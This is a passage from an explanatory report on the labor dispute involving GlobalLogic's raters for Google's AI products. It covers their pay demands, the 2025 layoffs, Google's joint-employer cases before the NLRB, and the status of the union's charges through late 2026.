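The Act lists twelve kinds of supervisory authority, including disciplining, rewarding, hiring and assigning employees, and a supervisor needs only one of them. GlobalLogic would have to prove that Levario had such authority, with evidence of what he could do to other raters' jobs or pay. Fraizer's and Eidelson's articles do not describe any such power. Handing out the next batch of prompts according to set instructions would probably not qualify, because it takes little independent judgment.

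Levario's title would not settle whether he was legally a supervisor. The Board found, for example, that Starbucks had illegally fired a "shift supervisor" who helped organize a store near Albany. An appeals court vacated that decision in May 2026 because it was not convinced that the Board had adequately considered contradictory evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Starbucks Wins Fifth Circuit Challenge to NLRB Firing Ruling* (2026). Pay can be a minor clue. Many raters told the union that their promotions came without a raise, which fits a job with more tasks better than one with real authority. The plan to have low-level leaders oversee performance reviews matters for Levario only if he already had that kind of power in February 2025.

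If GlobalLogic won this argument, the claim over his firing would probably fail, but the claim over the chat policy would survive because the policy also applied to hundreds of raters who did not supervise anyone.

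## Pay demands, layoffs and where the dispute stood in December 2026

In April 2025, two months after Levario's firing, the raters set out their demands in an open letter to Srinivas Shankar, GlobalLogic's chief executive; Vishal Anand, its head of the Americas; and Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud. The version that the Alphabet Workers Union published carries only the names of the generalist and super rater teams. Leaving out individual names was a sensible precaution because the company had just fired a prominent organizer.

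### The demand letter

The raters wanted GlobalLogic to draw up pay bands with representatives of both teams, then equalize pay within each band. They asked for raises for people who took on leadership roles, and for their overtime to be restored. They also wanted paid leave for temporary staff and agency raters, with back pay for every holiday since Thanksgiving 2024. A full-time generalist on the average wage lost about $840 in pay for the six days that winter.

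Other demands concerned job security. The raters wanted to know how long the programs and their contracts would last, and they asked for a reasonable path to permanent employment. They also wanted GlobalLogic to hire agency raters directly or move them to "new, reputable" agencies, so that the rates their pay was based on would be renegotiated.

The letter estimates the cost of turnover to show that a raise could pay for itself. It says replacing an entry-level employee costs 30 to 50 percent of a year's salary, so 50 resignations a month among people earning $36,000 would cost at least $540,000. Spread over 1,800 raters, that is about $1.73 an hour each, slightly more than GlobalLogic's average raise, which the letter puts at $1.68. But the 50 resignations are hypothetical, and a raise would have to prevent all of them to save that much. The savings also depend on GlobalLogic wanting to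 replace the people who left. It had just laid off hundreds of raters, so it may have welcomed some resignations.

The letter also argues, less convincingly, that the staffing agencies may be coordinating pay in violation of antitrust law, because their wages are mostly the same. Similar wages are poor evidence of coordination, because the agencies had the same client, GlobalLogic, which may have offered them all similar rates.

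Neither company seems to have publicly replied to the letter. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's article the next month, while Google said that Hitachi "is responsible for the employment conditions of their workers". GlobalLogic had no legal duty to negotiate over the letter, and there has been no published report since then that it met any of the demands.

### Data workers at other companies

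In September 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity published a study of US data workers. The 160 people surveyed earned a median of $15 an hour, below the $16 starting rate for GlobalLogic's generalists. The study is therefore a poor guide to GlobalLogic's pay, but it suggests that the company's raters were not the lowest paid in the industry.

Low hours reduced the raters' earnings further. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which the study converts to $22,620 a year, assuming 52 weeks of work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

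This is union research, and its recruitment methods probably attracted people with grievances, so the percentages can't be generalized to all US data workers. They do show that the raters' complaints about insecure hours and missing benefits were not limited to one supplier.

### The Austin order and the August layoffs

In July 2025 GlobalLogic ordered raters in Austin, Texas, to return to the office. Wired reported that the order was a particular problem for people who could not afford the travel, had a disability or cared for relatives. Such an order can shrink a workforce without layoffs because some people quit. Nobody has published a count of the raters who quit over it, or evidence that GlobalLogic intended them to.

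The next month, more than 200 people working on Google's AI products lost their jobs. They worked for GlobalLogic and other staffing companies, and they told reporters they had no warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). If all of them were among the 1,400 raters Fraizer counted in May, GlobalLogic's program lost about one in seven of its raters.

The workers alleged that the layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Some later coverage reported this allegation as fact. Outlook Business, for example, says in its headline that Google's moderators were "Fired for Demanding Better Pay", although its article relies on Wired's interviews with workers.

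GlobalLogic gave at least one of them a different reason. Andrew Lauzon, the super rater and AWU-CWA member, told Wired that when he asked why he had lost his job, the company cited a "ramp-down" on the project.

A ramp-down better explains how many people lost their jobs. The workforce had been shrinking since the first months of 2025, and the April letter already included a complaint about layoffs without warning, so the cuts cannot have started as a response to the letter. They may still have started after the January survey, since no published account gives their exact dates. Wired reported that GlobalLogic kept hiring while it cut existing staff, which is hard to explain by a shortage of work alone. The company may have needed different skills, or preferred newer and cheaper staff.

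Retaliation could explain whom GlobalLogic chose to lay off. The last published count of union members was 60, so most of the people laid off were probably not members. If GlobalLogic had chosen people at random, it would have laid off about nine of those 60. A much higher number would be good evidence of retaliation, but neither side has published how many members were laid off. An employer can also break the law by laying off a whole group, members or not, to discourage a union. That would be a drastic response to a union with so few members, and nothing published shows that GlobalLogic did this.

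Some workers suspected that AI was replacing them, and Gulf News used that claim in the headline of *Google mass layoff*. Wired saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically. These documents are stronger evidence than the workers' suspicion, but they show a plan, and the system may not have replaced any raters by August. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 36 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, so the worry was common well beyond GlobalLogic.

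Automation and the ramp-down could easily be the same explanation for the layoffs, because Google would buy fewer hours of rating if software did more of the work. Neither would rule out retaliation, since a company with a real business reason to cut 200 jobs can still use the cuts to get rid of organizers.

No known charge contests the August layoffs. The union filed both of its charges by the end of May, though Gulf News mentions the workers' NLRB filings in the same passage as the layoffs, which could suggest that they are related. The individual's charge in Florida came within six months of the layoffs and alleges retaliation, so it could be about one of them, but no public information connects the two. The usual deadline for a new charge over the layoffs passed in February 2026.

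### Google's position

Google again said it was not the employer. Its spokesperson, Courtenay Mencini, said the people laid off worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, Business Standard reported. In May, Google had named Hitachi as the employer. The difference matters to the union's case against Hitachi, though both answers may be loose descriptions of the same corporate group.

The union wants Alphabet to make sure suppliers like GlobalLogic respect workers' legal rights, according to Fortune (2025). Whether Google has legal duties of its own depends on how much control it has over the workers, and the NLRB has twice found that it had enough control over workers at other contractors.

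The first case involved YouTube Music workers in Austin employed by the contractor Cognizant. After they voted to unionize in April 2023, Google and Cognizant refused to bargain, and in January 2024 the Board ordered them to. (Fraizer's article puts the ruling a year later.) Google's contract for the team expired in February 2024, and Cognizant staff overseas took over the work. On April 22, 2025, the D.C. Circuit threw out both the order and the finding that Google was a joint employer. It held that the case was moot because the two companies no longer had the relationship on which that finding depended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Dodges Joint Employer Bargaining Order Via Court Test* (2025).

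The judges noted that the contract had expired on its own terms and that neither company had argued the case was moot. They did not decide whether the Board was right about Google, or find that Google had ended the contract to escape the order. The union still lost everything it had won, and it could lose a victory at GlobalLogic the same way.

The second case has lasted longer. Writers, designers and other Accenture Flex employees on Google's content creation team won certification of their union in November 2023. Google refused to bargain. Weykamp (2026) explains in *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* that federal law does not let a company challenge a union's certification directly in court. The company has to refuse to bargain, wait for the NLRB to rule against it and then appeal. Google called this route its "only option".

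The Board ruled on April 8, 2026, and ordered Google to bargain on request. Google argued that it had stopped maintaining wage or benefits standards for Accenture Flex in July 2024, and that this removed a critical part of the evidence against it. The Board refused to consider the change because Google had not raised it before the Board upheld the certification in November 2024.

In the NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026), the Board's Republicans, Chairman James Murphy and Member Scott Mayer, found only that Google could not reopen the original decision at this stage. They noted in a footnote that they had taken no part in that decision, and they left both sides free to argue the issue on appeal. The ruling therefore does not show that they think Google controls its contractors' staff. They also rejected the union's request for additional remedies.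 The third member, David Prouty, would have made Google compensate workers for measurable losses caused by its refusal.

Google said it would appeal. In a statement quoted by SHRM, it said it had "no objection to these Accenture employees electing to form a union" but did not think it should be involved in bargaining. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) replied that Google still had full control over the work and had reorganized its operations to get around the earlier ruling. The union wanted to keep the case out of the court in Washington, which it called conservative and dominated by Trump appointees.

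Google petitioned the D.C. Circuit and the union petitioned the Ninth Circuit, in San Francisco. A random draw, recorded in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Consolidation Order* (2026), sent both petitions to the Ninth. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Challenge to Joint Employer Ruling Heads to Ninth Cir* (2026) calls this a blow to Google because that court has largely sided with the NLRB. Law360's case page, *Alphabet Workers Union* (2026), lists nothing after the transfer in April. No decision had surfaced by early December.

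The Board has also restored its 2020 rule on joint employers, under which a company counts as one only if it has "substantial direct and immediate" control over core working conditions, according to LRI Online's *A Joint Employer Fight Will Head From The NLRB To Court* (2026). This changes less for Google than it might seem, because an NLRB official found that Google jointly employed the YouTube Music workers under the same standard, and the Accenture certification came before the Biden-era replacement was due to take effect.

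To require Google to bargain with them, GlobalLogic's raters would probably need evidence beyond its instructions for rating answers. Google's decision in December 2024 to stop raters from skipping prompts shows that it could direct their work. But if Google dropped its wage and benefits standards for GlobalLogic, as it says it did for Accenture Flex, the raters would lack some of the evidence the Accenture workers had. If they won an election, they could still bargain with GlobalLogic alone, as the Accenture workers have with Accenture, but GlobalLogic might say that it could not afford raises under its contract with Google.

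### What changed at the labor board

The lack of a quorum stopped only the Board itself from functioning, though Fraizer wrote in May 2025 that the NLRB as a whole was "unable to function" without one. In July 2025 the agency's Fort Worth office issued a complaint on one of the union's older charges over YouTube Music, according to the NLRB's *Cognizant; Google, LLC/Alphabet, Inc. (as joint employers)* (2023). In September government lawyers tried a case against Amazon before an NLRB judge.

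The loss of a quorum delayed the Board's ruling in the Accenture case. Both sides had filed their arguments by mid-April 2025, but the Board did not rule until almost a year later, three months after it regained its quorum. The GlobalLogic charges were still with regional offices, which could have investigated them and issued complaints throughout 2025, so the missing quorum does not explain why they had not done so. A shortage of investigators is a more likely reason. The missing quorum may have mattered indirectly, because an employer has less reason to settle when nobody can issue a final order against it.

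The restored Board can now finish cases, but it is less sympathetic to unions. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August 2026, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the Board would start rethinking union-friendly precedents from the Biden years. The Board's September decision on workers' outbursts would hurt the fired raters only if GlobalLogic said it had dismissed them for abusive behavior, and none of the published accounts mentions such behavior.

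The new intake procedure has also made it easier for charges to be dismissed before anyone looks at the merits. Union lawyers say the NLRB has dismissed charges for "failure to cooperate" after they missed deadlines it had not told them about, or did not fill in questionnaires asking for information it already had. Chen, who reported this on the labor law blog OnLabor, writes that the agency adopted the procedure at the end of 2025. AWU-CWA's charges are older, but the Florida charge dates from about the time of the change and its docket lists no lawyer for the person who filed it, so it may be at greater risk of such a dismissal.

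Chen also describes a proposed settlement of the Amazon case, in which the government had argued that Amazon had "overwhelming control" over a contractor's delivery drivers. The settlement would give the drivers two weeks' pay, with no admission of wrongdoing and no finding that Amazon was a joint employer. If the agency took the same approach to GlobalLogic, the raters could receive some money while Hitachi's responsibility remained undecided.

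### The three dockets

All three charges were open when last checked. The NLRB listed the union's February 2025 charge as open on December 21, 2025, with nothing on the docket after the amendment in May. The union's second charge was open on April 4, 2026, and the NLRB listed the Florida charge as open on November 24, 2026. For each of these two charges, the NLRB listed only the original filing.

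None of the dockets listed a complaint, a settlement or a dismissal. Each case had been open for at least ten months by then, much longer than the 7 to 14 weeks the agency calls typical. However, the information on the union's charges is old. The regional offices completed thousands of pending investigations in 2026, possibly including one or both of the Oakland cases.

An "open" listing is also weak evidence of how active a case is. The NLRB's *Cognizant Technology Solutions U.S. Corp. and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2023) still listed one of the union's charges against the two companies as open after a dismissal letter of March 25, 2025. The agency warns that its online dockets leave out some actions, so investigators may have taken statements from Levario and his managers without the docket showing it.

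There is no sign of an election petition or a union contract for GlobalLogic's raters. At the last membership count, the union was far short of the signatures it would need for a company-wide vote. It may also have had a legal reason to wait, since a petition naming Google as the raters' joint employer would give the labor board's Republican majority a chance to narrow what counts as control. Resident assistants at Stanford recently withdrew their petition amid similar fears for a 2016 precedent on student workers' bargaining rights, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.
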